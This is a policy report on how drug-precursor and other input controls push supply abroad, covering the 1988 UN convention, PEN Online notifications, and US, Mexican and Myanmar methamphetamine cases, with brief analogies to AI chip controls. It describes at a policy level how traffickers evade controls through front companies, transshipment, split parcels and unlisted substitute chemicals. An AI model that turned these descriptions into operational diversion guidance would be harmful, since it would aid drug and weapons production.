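# When controlled inputs move abroad: displacement and the need for near-universal participation

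## Input controls and why supply moves to other countries

An input control is a legal limit on making, selling or moving something needed to make a dangerous product. For example, most countries ban methamphetamine and also restrict ephedrine, a decongestant from which illegal laboratories make it. Governments use or propose similar limits on the chemicals used to make nerve agents, the advanced chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and made-to-order DNA, which a skilled person might use to build a dangerous virus. A precursor is a chemical from which someone makes a drug or a chemical weapon. Scheduling a substance means putting it on a legal list of controlled items.

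Input controls are national laws, even where a treaty requires them, but most of the inputs are traded internationally. If one state restricts an input, buyers can try to get it from another state. Displacement occurs when production, sourcing or diversion moves from a state that controls an input to one that controls it weakly or not at all. Diversion occurs when a lawfully made input goes to a forbidden use.

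### Why governments control the input

A finished drug is easy to hide and already in criminals' hands, but its precursor usually starts out as an ordinary industrial good with a manufacturer, an invoice and a customs declaration that the state can check. Regulators hope that making these chemicals scarcer will reduce the supply of the drug, raise its street price and leave fewer users. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 such interventions and judged 14 of them effective. In the most successful cases, prices doubled or hospital admissions fell by half, and the effects lasted from a few months to seven years. This record is better than drug enforcement's usual reputation, though fewer than half of the interventions were effective.

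Input controls are attractive because finding a large shipment of a declared chemical is much easier than finding the doses that could be made from it. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the United Nations body that monitors the drug treaties, runs a system through which exporting countries warn importing countries of chemical shipments before they leave. *UN drug alert stops shipment* (Mishra, 2026) reports that authorities used the system to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough for up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses.

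With AI the dangerous product is software, and anyone with a copy can make more. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for controlling chips because data, algorithms and trained models are so easy to share. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips in data centers that draw a lot of power, and regulators can count both the chips and the computing they do. A few firms also dominate several key steps in making chips. The case for controlling DNA synthesis is that a synthesis provider, a company that makes DNA or RNA from a sequence the customer sends, can read the sequence before making anything, whereas a finished virus can multiply without any further purchase.

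Most of these inputs have lawful uses, so a government cannot simply ban them. INCB's *Precursors* (2025) notes that sellers offer many of the relevant chemicals openly on the web and that only a small portion goes to illegal manufacture. A government has to allow the lawful trade while picking out the orders meant for illegal manufacture, and diversion happens when it misses one. The report records a suspected case of diversion in which the exporter had properly announced a shipment of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from Europe to Africa.

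### What can move

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, make a chemical that goes mostly into paint. A makes 500 tons a year, B makes 300 and C makes 200. A man who runs an illegal drug laboratory in A needs ten tons a year, which he has been buying from a local factory under a false company name. A and B then start requiring a license for every sale and checking who the buyers are, but C has no such rule.

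The purchase can move abroad if he orders his ten tons from an existing factory in C and smuggles them home, so that only the supplier changes. Something like this may have happened after the Czech Republic tightened its rules on methamphetamine precursors in 2009. Arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not fall. In a study reviewed by Giommoni and colleagues, the researchers suggested that organized groups had begun buying in neighboring countries with weaker rules. They offered this as an explanation for the missing effect and did not observe the purchases.

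Production can move as well. The man closes his laboratory in A, opens another in C beside the supply, and ships the finished drug back. Or an unrelated investor in C builds a second factory to serve the customers that A and B now turn away. Either change increases C's capacity, and if C tightens its controls later, it will have to deal with an established industry.

In other cases, only the route changes, and the chemical still comes from A. A trading firm in C poses as a paint maker, gets a license to import ten tons from A, and sends the drums on to the laboratory. Sending goods through a third country to their real destination is called transshipment. A's records show a lawful export, and the diversion happens in C, where nobody checks for it.

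The wording of some real controls leaves this detour open. Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026) describes a Chinese rule that requires permits to export 18 listed chemicals to those three countries and 41 to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. Exports of these chemicals to other countries need no such permit. An exporter who declared another country as the destination could therefore ship without one, even if the cargo ended up in one of the six. The rule is not evidence that anyone does this, but its effect on Mexico depends partly on what customs officers in other countries ask.

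Supply moves to other countries mainly because of price. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) argues that as precursors become harder to find, production costs rise until suppliers develop new technologies or new sources, perhaps in other countries. Existing producers don't have to relocate for supply to move. When Turkey all but stopped illicit opium production in the 1970s, the shortage may have raised prices enough to draw farmers elsewhere into the trade, according to *Popping the Balloon Effect* (Windle and Farrell, 2012).

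Windle and Farrell object to the popular image of a balloon that, when squeezed on one side, bulges by the same amount on the other. Traffickers had reasons for choosing their original places and routes, so they lose time, money and contacts when forced to move, and some give up. Enforcement in one place can also deter people in another, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Windle and Farrell cite a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention, in which 68 found no displacement and none found that all the crime had moved.

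That is good evidence against assuming total displacement, but weaker evidence about precursors or chips. The review covered crime prevention in general, and Windle and Farrell say that much research on the drug trade remains to be done. A burglar has to learn a new neighborhood, while a chemical broker may only have to change one line on an order form. The fraction that moves, which economists studying carbon prices call the leakage rate, probably varies widely between inputs.

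### Substitution is a separate problem

The "new technologies" in Reuter and Caulkins' account are a different response called substitution, in which the maker switches to another input. Chemists working for traffickers design close relatives of a listed precursor solely to fall outside the list. One of these, alpha-phenylacetoacetonitrile, converts easily into a controlled ingredient of methamphetamine. Governments reported 147 chemicals to INCB in connection with incidents over one year, and only 18 of them were under international control.

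Displacement and substitution are easy to confuse in the evidence because in both cases seizures of the listed chemical fall at home and the drug keeps coming. But if the man in A switches to an unlisted chemical from a nearby factory, C has played no part, and persuading C to adopt the rule would achieve nothing. Wider participation addresses displacement, while substitution calls for a longer or better-written list. The two can also occur together, when a laboratory changes both its recipe and its supplier, and researchers who count only the listed chemical will then misjudge both.

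### What it means for a state to take part

A state's participation in a control regime has three levels. It is formal when the state has joined, implemented when the state has passed the laws and set up the offices, and enforced when officials check shipments and punish violations. Treaty bodies know that a state can reach one level without reaching the next. The OPCW (2025), the organization that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, reports every year on how far its members have put the treaty into national law. INCB finds that some parties to the 1988 United Nations drug convention have yet to establish an authority responsible for precursors.

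Enforcement is the level researchers know least about. None of the 26 studies in the review by Giommoni and colleagues examined it in depth, so even for the successful controls, it is unclear whether the rule itself or the intensity of policing made them succeed.

Two kinds of state can therefore cause a regime to fail. Holdouts have relevant supply or transit but stay outside the regime. Other states join but lack the inspectors, laboratories or honest courts to carry out what they signed. Holdouts have chosen to stay out, so other states can try to change their incentives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, would do this by allowing sales of AI chips to members and forbidding sales to non-members. Such pressure does little for a government that is willing to comply but unable to. It needs money and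 training, such as the course on the shipment warning system that INCB and the UN drugs office gave to 20 officials from eight countries in Asia and Oceania.

A smuggler may find a member country with weak enforcement more useful than a known holdout. Exporters and customs officers elsewhere tend to be suspicious of shipments to a holdout, while shipments to a fellow member look routine.

Coverage is the share of an input's world supply that comes from states enforcing the control. In the invented example it is 80 percent, because A and B make 800 of the 1,000 tons. If C signs the treaty but doesn't enforce it, coverage stays at 80 percent even though every producer has joined. Coverage of 80 percent also doesn't stop 80 percent of the illegal trade, because the man needs only ten tons and could get all of them from C, which makes 200.

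AI chips are initially much easier to control. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, observes that a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, so a few governments can cover nearly all new production. It also judges that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold. Export controls on chips depend on someone being able to detect diversion through third countries, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no way to do this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries could eventually build their own chip industries, which would end the current opportunity for control.

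### Why seizures are poor evidence of displacement

If seizures rise in country C after country A tightens its rules, the most obvious explanation is that the trade has moved to C, but the rise can also come from more searches. UNODC's *Drug Trafficking and Cultivation* (2026), the notes to the UN drugs office's own statistics, defines a seizure as an action by a law enforcement agency. Suppose that 10,000 containers pass through a port in C each year and 100 of them hold smuggled precursors. If officers open 500 at random, they will find about five. If they open 1,000 the next year, they will find about ten, and recorded seizures will have doubled while the traffic stayed the same.

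INCB warns that its own figures on reported seizures generally reflect the level of enforcement at the time. It adds that many seizures result from cooperation between several countries, as when police let a known shipment travel on to see who collects it, so the place of seizure can exaggerate a country's role. Seizure data can just as easily understate a region's role. Police in West Asia seize large quantities of captagon, a drug based on amphetamine, yet no government reported a seizure of amphetamine precursors in or next to that region. Somebody is presumably supplying the laboratories, but the precursor seizure data show no sign of it.

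Seizure weights are also hard to compare between countries. Many governments report seized pills by number, and UNODC converts them into weight using regional averages. It counts a methamphetamine tablet as 90 milligrams in most of Asia and 250 in North America, so a million tablets are recorded as 90 kilograms in one region and 250 in the other. There are good forensic reasons for using different averages, but a reader who looks only at the weights could mistake the result for a difference in trade.

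Price and purity are somewhat better guides. UNODC calls shifts in them relatively good indicators of supply and says that short-term changes tend to show up in purity first. Even when a change is real, attributing it to a control requires a comparison. After a 1989 American law on drug chemicals, hospital admissions for methamphetamine in California fell by 35 percent. But Reuter and Caulkins note that emergency-room mentions of marijuana, which needs no precursor, fell nationally by about a third in the same period, so something besides the law may have contributed to the decline in California.

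It is harder still to attribute a shift abroad to a control. According to InSight Crime, a news outlet that covers organized crime in the Americas, Reuter has argued that data on drug flows are too unreliable to establish how far enforcement causes routes to change. Smugglers also choose countries for their location, a shared language or corrupt officials, and these factors can change while the control does not. A convincing case would show supply of the same input falling inside the regime and rising outside it soon afterwards, preferably using prices or trade records that do not depend on the police. Where such evidence exists, it can help to show how much supply can stay outside the regime before the control stops working, and the value of the control depends on that amount.

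## The 1988 drug convention: almost every state has joined, far fewer carry it out

The main treaty on drug precursors is the United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances of 1988. Two earlier treaties, of 1961 and 1971, dealt with the drugs themselves, and the parties to both held that control required coordinated and universal action (INCB, 2026). The 1988 convention extended control to the chemicals. Its parties are 191 states and the European Union. Only Equatorial Guinea, Kiribati, Papua New Guinea, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Tuvalu remain outside, and none of them is a major chemical producer. But near-universal membership alone does not stop traffickers from moving to other countries.

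### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the convention requires parties to monitor the manufacture and distribution of listed precursor chemicals at home, monitor international trade in them, work with the chemical industry and with each other, and provide for seizures. Parties must also report to INCB every year on form D, which covers the listed chemicals they have seized, any unlisted chemicals that turned up in illegal manufacture, and the methods of diversion and manufacture. In Estonia, an inspector at the State Agency of Medicines filled in the form for 2024.

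The convention has two lists of chemicals, Table I and Table II. INCB recommends an addition, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of member states, decides on it. The UN Secretary-General then informs all governments, and the decision takes effect 180 days later. On 19 March 2024 the Commission added 18 chemicals to Table I, bringing the total across both tables to 51, according to INCB's precursor report for 2024, *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment* (2025). Sixteen were designer precursors with no known lawful use, and two were the fentanyl precursors 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone. The listing took effect on 3 December, so anyone who wanted to stock up or change recipe had more than eight months to do it.

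Adding precursors to the control lists depends on governments agreeing, which has become harder in other parts of drug policy. The Commission used to adopt its resolutions by consensus, but in 2024, for the first time in its history, it put two to a vote, and in 2025 members asked for a vote on every draft. INCB attributes the disputes to cannabis, harm reduction and similar questions, and the 2024 precursor listings were still adopted.

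### How a pre-export notification works

An exporting country's advance warning is formally called a pre-export notification. In the earlier example, a trading firm in country C posed as a paint maker and ordered ten tons of a chemical from country A. Suppose now that the chemical is listed in one of the convention's tables and both countries are parties to the convention.

Once C's government has formally requested notifications, every party that exports to C must send them. When the order arrives, A's precursor authority enters it in INCB's warning system, PEN Online, with details of the exporting and importing companies. An official in C opens the notification and checks that the importing company exists, makes paint, and is large enough to use ten tons. If the company fails these checks, C objects and the two governments can suspend or stop the shipment; otherwise it goes ahead.

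In the year to November 2024, 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 notifications, and importing governments objected to 8 percent of them, or roughly 2,750. These objections are a poor measure of attempted diversions. INCB reports that most were administrative, and that governments later released most of the shipments after finding no evidence of illegal activity.

The check can fail on either side. If C has never asked for notifications, A has no duty to send one. If C has asked but nobody there opens the message, no objection will come, and A has only its own knowledge of the buyer to go on. Messages go unopened fairly often. Governments have sent about 500,000 notifications since the system opened in 2006, and recipients have viewed 85 percent of them, which leaves about 75,000 unread, according to INCB's July 2025 slides, *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug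 manufacturing*. If A does not take part, C gets no warning, and its customs officers have to recognize the chemical on arrival from papers the sender wrote.

Even a notification that works as intended covers only the journey the exporter declares. In the suspected diversion of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine mentioned earlier, France had notified a shipment to Libya totalling one ton. INCB itself identified the shipment as suspicious and met with the countries concerned. It now believes the chemicals were diverted inside the European Union. If so, the diversion happened in a region with some of the strictest precursor laws. Better checks in Libya might have exposed a false buyer, but they could not have protected the shipment in transit.

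### Estimates of need, and free trade zones

An official judging an order needs to know roughly how much of the chemical the importing country uses. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs has therefore asked governments to estimate their annual legitimate requirements, the amounts they expect to import for lawful purposes. The request covers ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and two other chemicals used to make amphetamines and ecstasy. If a country estimates that it needs 1,000 kilograms of pseudoephedrine a year and its importers have already ordered 900, an exporting country has good reason to query an order for 500 more. In 2024, INCB asked several governments for explanations because notified shipments had exceeded the estimates or come close.

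Many of the estimates are too old or too high to help much. Although 185 governments have supplied at least one, more than 45 countries and territories have figures that are over ten years old. Several others have claimed needs far above what they import, and a trafficker can place a large order under an inflated estimate without attracting attention. Fentanyl precursors have no such estimates because the Commission's request does not cover them.

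INCB regards a similar system for finished medicines as a major success. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) says that diversion of lawfully made psychotropic medicines has virtually stopped because the system's estimates apply to every state, whether or not it has joined the treaties. INCB is judging its own work, and the licensed trade in medicines is probably easier to watch than the trade in industrial chemicals. Still, the precursor system lacks the universal coverage that INCB credits for this success, because a country that has not asked for notifications has no right to them.

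Free trade zones make it harder to know who the buyer is. In these areas, often beside ports, traders can unload, store, repack and re-export goods with fewer customs formalities than elsewhere. A consignment may change owners and get new paperwork there before anyone formally imports it, and the final buyer may be a company that the original notification did not mention. In its precursor report for 2023, INCB described an operation to raise awareness of diversion through such zones. The amount diverted through them is unknown.

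### How many governments do the work

The table gives INCB's counts of what governments had done by November 2024. Some of them include territories and states outside the convention.

| Step | Governments |
|---|---|
| Joined the convention | 191 |
| Supplied at least one estimate of annual need | 185 |
| Obtained access to PEN Online | 169 |
| Used PEN Online regularly | 145 |
| Formally asked to receive notifications | 122 |
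| Filed the annual return for 2023 by 1 November 2024 | 115 |
| Filed that return by the deadline of 30 June 2024 | 81 |
| Described methods of diversion and manufacture in it | 33 |

These figures have changed little since. The slides from July 2025 list 191 parties and 170 countries and territories registered with PEN Online. Mishra reports that more than 190 countries and territories cooperated through PEN Online in 2025, but this higher figure may include places that appeared only as destinations.

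Many of the governments that don't report are small island states, and a late return from one such as Tonga does little harm. Forty states had filed nothing for at least five years, and 26 of those had filed nothing for ten years or more. But Iran, Peru, Viet Nam and Nigeria, which sits on INCB's task force on precursors, also filed no return for 2023. INCB learns of new chemicals and new methods of diversion from these returns. Only 33 governments described those methods, so INCB has to infer much about them from other information.

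The count of states probably makes the regime look weaker than it is. INCB says authorities in most major trading countries actively use PEN Online, so the regime must cover much more of the lawful trade than 81 on-time returns out of 191 would suggest. The gaps are mostly among importers. About 40 governments in Africa and Oceania have not asked for notifications, and 11 in those regions have not set up a precursor authority that could read them. These countries make few of the chemicals, but traffickers can declare one as the destination for chemicals made elsewhere.

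Membership is not a reliable sign of a state's willingness to carry out the convention. Somalia has not joined, but in 2024 it asked to receive notifications for every chemical in both tables, which dozens of parties have never done. It has also asked INCB for help with joining.

Even if every state took part, most of the chemicals in use would remain outside the compulsory system. The incident reports mentioned earlier included 147 chemicals, 14 of which were fillers and cutting agents. The convention's two tables covered only 18 of the other 133, or about one in seven. These figures count different chemicals, and the shares by weight could be quite different.

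For unlisted chemicals, INCB opened a voluntary version of the system, PEN Online Light, in October 2022. Fifteen governments had used it to announce exports by November 2024, and importing governments had objected to about 13 percent of the notifications, a higher rate than for the listed chemicals. The objections mostly concerned common industrial chemicals such as caustic soda and acetic acid. Exporters had sent 2,400 voluntary notifications by July 2025, compared with 30,000 to 35,000 a year through the compulsory system.

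### The shipment stopped in March 2025

The three tons of fentanyl precursor that authorities stopped in March 2025 were 1-boc-4-piperidone, one of the two fentanyl precursors listed three months earlier. INCB estimates that a laboratory could have made between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl from that amount. The figure of 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses is based on the top of that range, at roughly two milligrams per dose.

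The timing is the best evidence that the listing mattered. Before December 2024, the convention did not oblige any country to announce such a shipment. Exporting governments could send a voluntary notification, but only 15 had ever done so for any chemical. Once the chemical was in Table I, a large order from an ordinary supplier came with a notification to the importing country, and in this case somebody acted on it. The three-ton shipment was also small, about one ten-thousandth of the 32,000 tons of chemicals that PEN Online covered in 2024, not counting those measured in liters.

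A treaty listing binds companies only once it becomes national law, which can take longer. China's controls on the chemical, for example, took effect only on 20 July 2025, according to the company APA Engineering.

When the UN Information Service announced the case, it did not name the exporting or importing country or explain what had aroused suspicion. An official may have recognized a false company, or the importing country may have had no use for three tons of a chemical with few buyers. The difference matters because a trafficker can get around the first kind of check with a better front company. It is also unclear whether the buyer later found the chemical elsewhere, in which case the stop only delayed production of the fentanyl.

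The case also doesn't show how much moves without notification. A trafficker who knows that a government will announce a declared three-ton order can mislabel the drums or split the order into parcels. *Companies Shipping Chemicals* (Houck 2025) describes a seizure in Eagle Pass, Texas, of five packages holding 26.4 kilograms of the same chemical and 139 kilograms of another. A shipping company in North Carolina agreed to pay $400,000 to settle allegations that it had transshipped them. By INCB's conversion, the 26.4 kilograms would yield 12 to 29 kilograms of fentanyl, or roughly 6 to 14 million potentially lethal doses. The settlement came less than four months after the treaty listing, so the seizure probably predated the listing and no notification would have been due. But the parcels show that traffickers don't need to ship this chemical by the ton.

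Small consignments seem to be common. Governments shared more than 500 incidents through INCB's reporting platform in the year to November 2024, and over 230 of them occurred at airports or at mail and parcel facilities. The total includes equipment such as pill presses and depends on where officers search, so it does not measure the share of precursors that travels by parcel.

Successful stops are also hard to count. Only nine governments included stopped shipments in their returns for 2023, and most of those stops appear to have been administrative. INCB knows of other shipments that authorities stopped on evidence of possible diversion but never reported. Because neither stopped nor undetected shipments are properly counted, nobody can calculate what fraction of attempted diversions the system catches.

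## Methamphetamine precursors: from the United States to Mexico, China and India

Most evidence on precursor controls comes from methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant and the subject of 23 of the 26 studies that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed. Making it requires no crop, so production can move anywhere chemicals can reach. The main precursors have long been ephedrine and the closely related pseudoephedrine, which drug companies put into cold medicines. The United States began restricting these precursors in 1988, and Mexico made deep cuts to them from 2005. Traffickers responded by changing the products they bought, the countries they bought them from and eventually the chemicals they used.

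### American controls and the shortage of 1995

A 1988 US law, in force from November 1989, required importers and distributors to record their sales of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine powder. The average purity of methamphetamine in the United States fell by about 17 percentage points, but it began to recover three years later. Illegal laboratories switched to tablets, which the law did not cover.

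In 1993 Congress closed part of this gap by requiring sellers of ephedrine tablets to keep records too, starting on 16 April 1994. Soon afterwards, officers began finding pseudoephedrine products and medicines that combined ephedrine with another drug, which the rules still exempted, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized At Clandestine Methamphetamine Laboratories*. Laws passed in 1996 and 2000 tightened the limits on shop sales but left out blister packs. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) reports that producers responded to each federal law by switching to a source that was still unregulated. In those years they could often find one within the United States.

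The worst shortage began in mid-1995, when the authorities shut down a company that had been diverting precursors. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared prices, purity, hospital records and arrests in California before and after. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent, felony methamphetamine arrests by 50 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana stayed the same, so a general change in drug use or hospital practice is unlikely to explain the declines. The study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

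In a later paper, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg describe the reduction in supply as probably one of the two largest and most abrupt in any developed country in 40 years. Even so, the price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests took longer, but all were close to their old levels within 18 months.

It is unclear which government action caused the fall in purity. Some of the new rules on tablets took effect in August 1995, weeks after the disruption began. A separate team led by the drug researcher James Cunningham attributed a purity drop of 68 percentage points to those rules. Giommoni and colleagues list the rules and the company's closure as two effective interventions. But a drug that is 90 percent pure cannot lose about 70 points twice in a few months, so the two studies almost certainly measured the same drop.

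The 1995 figures also don't show where the replacement supply came from, but two indirect signs point to Mexico. After the federal controls of this period, purity recovered faster in the Southwest than elsewhere, and smoking, which was more typical of Mexican methamphetamine, became more common among users in California. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, thinks easier access to Mexican precursors probably explains the faster recovery.

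### Retail limits and imports from Mexico

By the early 2000s many small American laboratories depended on cold medicine from ordinary shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much a customer could buy. Most also required identification and made shops keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. A federal law of 2005 applied similar rules nationwide in 2006.

Because states adopted the limits at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare changes in states with limits to changes in states that did not yet have them. They estimate that the limits reduced the number of laboratories by 36 percent but domestic production by only about 25 percent, because most of the laboratories that disappeared were small. They found no change in the price of methamphetamine, in positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients, or in drug arrests. They attribute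 this to users switching to methamphetamine from outside their state, and DEA evidence that Mexican imports rose at about the same time supports their explanation. If consumption stayed the same, imports replaced all of the lost production, and the leakage rate was about 100 percent.

Freylejer and Orr (2023), as reported by Giommoni and colleagues, estimate that American producers' costs rose by 114 to 190 percent under the limits. The price of methamphetamine rose by 30 to 35 percent near the Mexican border and by 40 to 55 percent in the areas farthest from it. The share of imports rose from around 60 percent to between 75 and 85 percent near the border, and from 40 percent to between 60 and 75 percent in the farthest areas. This switch to Mexican methamphetamine offset 62 to 83 percent of the limits' effect on prices.

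That range describes prices, not a leakage rate, though the two are related. Suppose an area near the border consumes 100 kilograms, 60 from Mexico and 40 produced locally. After the limits, higher prices reduce consumption to 95 kilograms, and Mexico supplies 80 percent of it, or 76 kilograms. Local production falls by 21 kilograms, to 19, while imports rise by 16. The leakage rate is 16 divided by 21, or 76 percent.

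The two studies disagree about price, and the available price data come from police purchases that do not represent the whole market. Giommoni and colleagues call price increases of 30 to 55 percent minimal, which seems like an understatement. But both studies indicate that imports replaced most of the lost production. Mexican suppliers already had more than half the market near the border, so they didn't have to build a new business.

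### Mississippi's prescription law

In July 2010 Mississippi went further and required a prescription for medicines containing pseudoephedrine. In *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) tested the law's effect on laboratories and prices. The lead author, economist Scott Cunningham, was not involved in the James Cunningham team's work.

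No single state had Mississippi's mix of laboratories, population and unemployment, so a simple comparison with a neighboring state could mislead. The researchers instead used a weighted average made up almost entirely of Tennessee, Washington, D.C., Missouri and Kentucky, choosing the weights so that the average matched Mississippi before the law. Over the following two years, police in Mississippi seized 766 small laboratories, 77 percent fewer than the 3,403 expected from the comparison. When the researchers ran the same calculation for the other states, as if each had passed the law, none showed as large an effect.

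The study found no detectable effect on the price of methamphetamine in Mississippi. The most likely reason is that people there bought it from elsewhere, which would be displacement across state lines. But the price data were noisy, so a modest rise could have escaped notice, and the study had no data on use. Perhaps these laboratories, each able to make less than two ounces at a time, had supplied so little of the market that there was not much to replace.

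The comparison may be biased because Tennessee, which borders Mississippi, makes up 29 percent of it. If producers moved there, the predicted number of laboratories would be too high and the law would look more effective than it was. This is probably a minor problem, because James Cunningham's team found a 50 percent drop in Mississippi and no change in nearby states. Closing small laboratories is useful in itself because they are dangerous and leave toxic waste, but it doesn't seem to have made the drug scarcer.

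### Mexico cuts its imports

Mexico's legal imports of pseudoephedrine reached 216 tons in 2004. The health regulator, COFEPRIS, concluded that drug companies' orders reflected illegal demand as well as medical need. It barred distributors and middlemen from importing the chemical, leaving only manufacturers, and capped each import permit at 500 kilograms. Shipments could enter only through Mexico City's airport and the ports of Manzanillo and Veracruz. The monthly imports in COFEPRIS's *Control de la pseudoefedrina en Mexico* (2007) add up as follows.

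| Quarter | 2005 (tons) | 2006 (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 75.5 | 14.0 |
| April to June | 30.3 | 14.9 |
| July to September | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| October to December | 21.6 | 2.6 |
| Year | 132.8 | 45.5 |

Imports fell by 66 percent in one year and by almost 80 percent from the 2004 peak. Most of the fall came before November 2005, the date James Cunningham's team gave for the import restrictions, so a statistical test that begins then will miss most of it. Giommoni criticizes the team for making premature assumptions about when a control starts to work, and the import figures are a reason for caution about such assumptions.

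In March 2007 Mexican authorities moved against Unimed Pharm Chem de México, a pharmaceutical company whose head they suspected of importing pseudoephedrine without authorization, and seized more than $200 million in cash. Afterwards, admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56 percent in Mexico and 48 percent in Texas, and the share of Americans who reported using the drug in the past year fell by 35 percent. In September 2007 the Mexican government decided to stop issuing import licenses for ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, and in July 2008 it banned nearly all uses of them.

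The ban itself had little measurable effect. Treatment admissions in Mexico fell by 15 percent, and the American indicators did not change. Mexico had already cut off most of the legal supply by the time the ban took effect, so there was little left to remove. The result therefore doesn't mean that a ban is weaker than a prosecution.

Some production also moved back to the United States. Seizures of small American laboratories rose again from 2007, and Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker attribute the rebound partly to Mexico's restrictions. Buyers got around the American limits by working in groups, with each person buying a small, legal amount from a pharmacy.

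### The route through Argentina and Central America

*Chemical Controls*, the US State Department's 2007 review, describes increased smuggling through Central America as a likely result of the Mexican ban. Traffickers were already sending precursors through countries with weak controls. The review also describes Operation Crystal Flow, in which 65 countries monitored the trade in ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from January to June 2007. They suspended, stopped or seized 53 tons of the chemicals, more than Mexico had legally imported in all of 2006. Over 47 tons were bound for Africa or due to pass through it, often with forged import permits. Some of the suspended shipments may have been legitimate, and not all of the chemicals were necessarily bound for Mexico. But the amount shows that traffickers could look for very large supplies elsewhere.

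Central and South America became more important as transit regions over the next two years. INCB's *Precursors and chemicals frequently used in the illicit manufacture of narcotic drugs* (2010) reports that smugglers were taking raw ephedrine and pseudoephedrine to Central America, with Mexico as the final destination. Some consignments passed through Europe or North America, but traffickers increasingly used other Central and South American countries. Argentina, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Panama introduced or tightened precursor controls during the same reporting year.

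The timing fits displacement from Mexico, but the size of the shift is less certain. INCB's evidence consists of suspicious shipments and seizures, which do not establish how many more tons Argentina or Guatemala imported after Mexico closed to precursor imports. Without those amounts, nobody can calculate a leakage rate. New laws are also weak evidence of scale, since a government may act on a few alarming cases or at INCB's request.

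Traffickers changed their routes and also switched from raw chemicals to finished medicines. Attempts to divert the raw chemicals fell sharply, and 70 percent of the suspicious cases that INCB identified now involved finished medicines. Transit countries imported the raw chemical, and companies there made it into tablets and shipped them to the Americas. The 1988 convention controls the chemicals but not finished medicines that contain them, so a country could comply fully and still let the tablets cross its borders without a pre-export notification. Mexico's regulator had already concluded in 2007 that other countries handling pseudoephedrine needed similarly strict rules.

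### New chemicals from China and India

Mexican laboratories also switched to precursors based on a chemical called P-2-P. Forensic chemists can detect the switch in the finished drug because methamphetamine has two mirror-image forms, one much stronger than the other, and their proportions vary with the precursor. After Mexico's restrictions of November 2005, the strong form's share of American police samples fell by about 40 percent, while other types became more common. Giommoni notes that weaker methamphetamine may explain part of the fall in treatment admissions, even if as many people were using the drug.

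This evidence is better than most because it doesn't depend on which precursors customs officers find. Precursor seizures are consistent with it. UNODC's *Methamphetamine supply in North America*, part of the World Drug Report 2026, finds that Mexico accounted for most of the region's precursor seizures from 2020 to 2024, mainly P-2-P and related chemicals. The United States and Canada seized far less, mostly pseudoephedrine and ephedrine. The new method didn't leave American users with a weak drug for long, and purity in the United States held steady at around 95 percent from 2021 to 2024.

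The change also gave Mexican producers a wider choice of foreign suppliers. In Reuters' *Mexican navy flags surge in usage of chemicals for meth production* (2024), four navy officials at Manzanillo describe rising flows of unregulated industrial chemicals, with imports from China used to make methamphetamine and fentanyl. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026) finds that the volume of precursor shipments has been broadly stable since 2020, but the routes, intermediary countries and sending companies have changed.

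India's role dates from the trade in older precursors such as ephedrine. In one case, the DEA suspended a shipment of 3,000 kilograms of ephedrine from India to the United States because products made from the customer's earlier imports had turned up at illegal laboratories. India's role in the newer precursor trade is clearer for fentanyl than for methamphetamine.

### Shan State: production where the government does not enforce

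Shan State, in eastern Myanmar, is one of the world's largest centers of methamphetamine production. Myanmar belongs to the 1988 convention, but armed groups control much of the state, and some protect or tax the trade. *The Mekong Methamphetamine Economy* (Eligh, 2026), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that many commanders of the United Wa State Army, one of the largest groups, have stopped running laboratories and now rent out territory and security to outside criminals. Myanmar's military and allied border militias dominate precursor imports.

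A common view is that the military coup of February 2021 caused production to surge by driving out the police. Supporters of this view point to larger seizures in neighboring countries and falling prices. Eligh disagrees on several grounds:

- The police had been absent from the main production areas long before the coup, and those areas stayed fairly stable afterwards.
- Drug prices in Myanmar had been falling for years, and so had the prices of heroin and ketamine.
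- Seizures inside Myanmar fell after the coup, so more of the existing output could have reached Thailand and lowered prices there.

Eligh concludes that production has been rising for decades and that the coup did not change the trend. His argument against the claim that production surged after the coup is convincing, but his account of production is limited because Myanmar's military refused interviews and the researchers judged many of the interviews they did get to be unreliable. They checked interviews mainly against field observations and social media posts.

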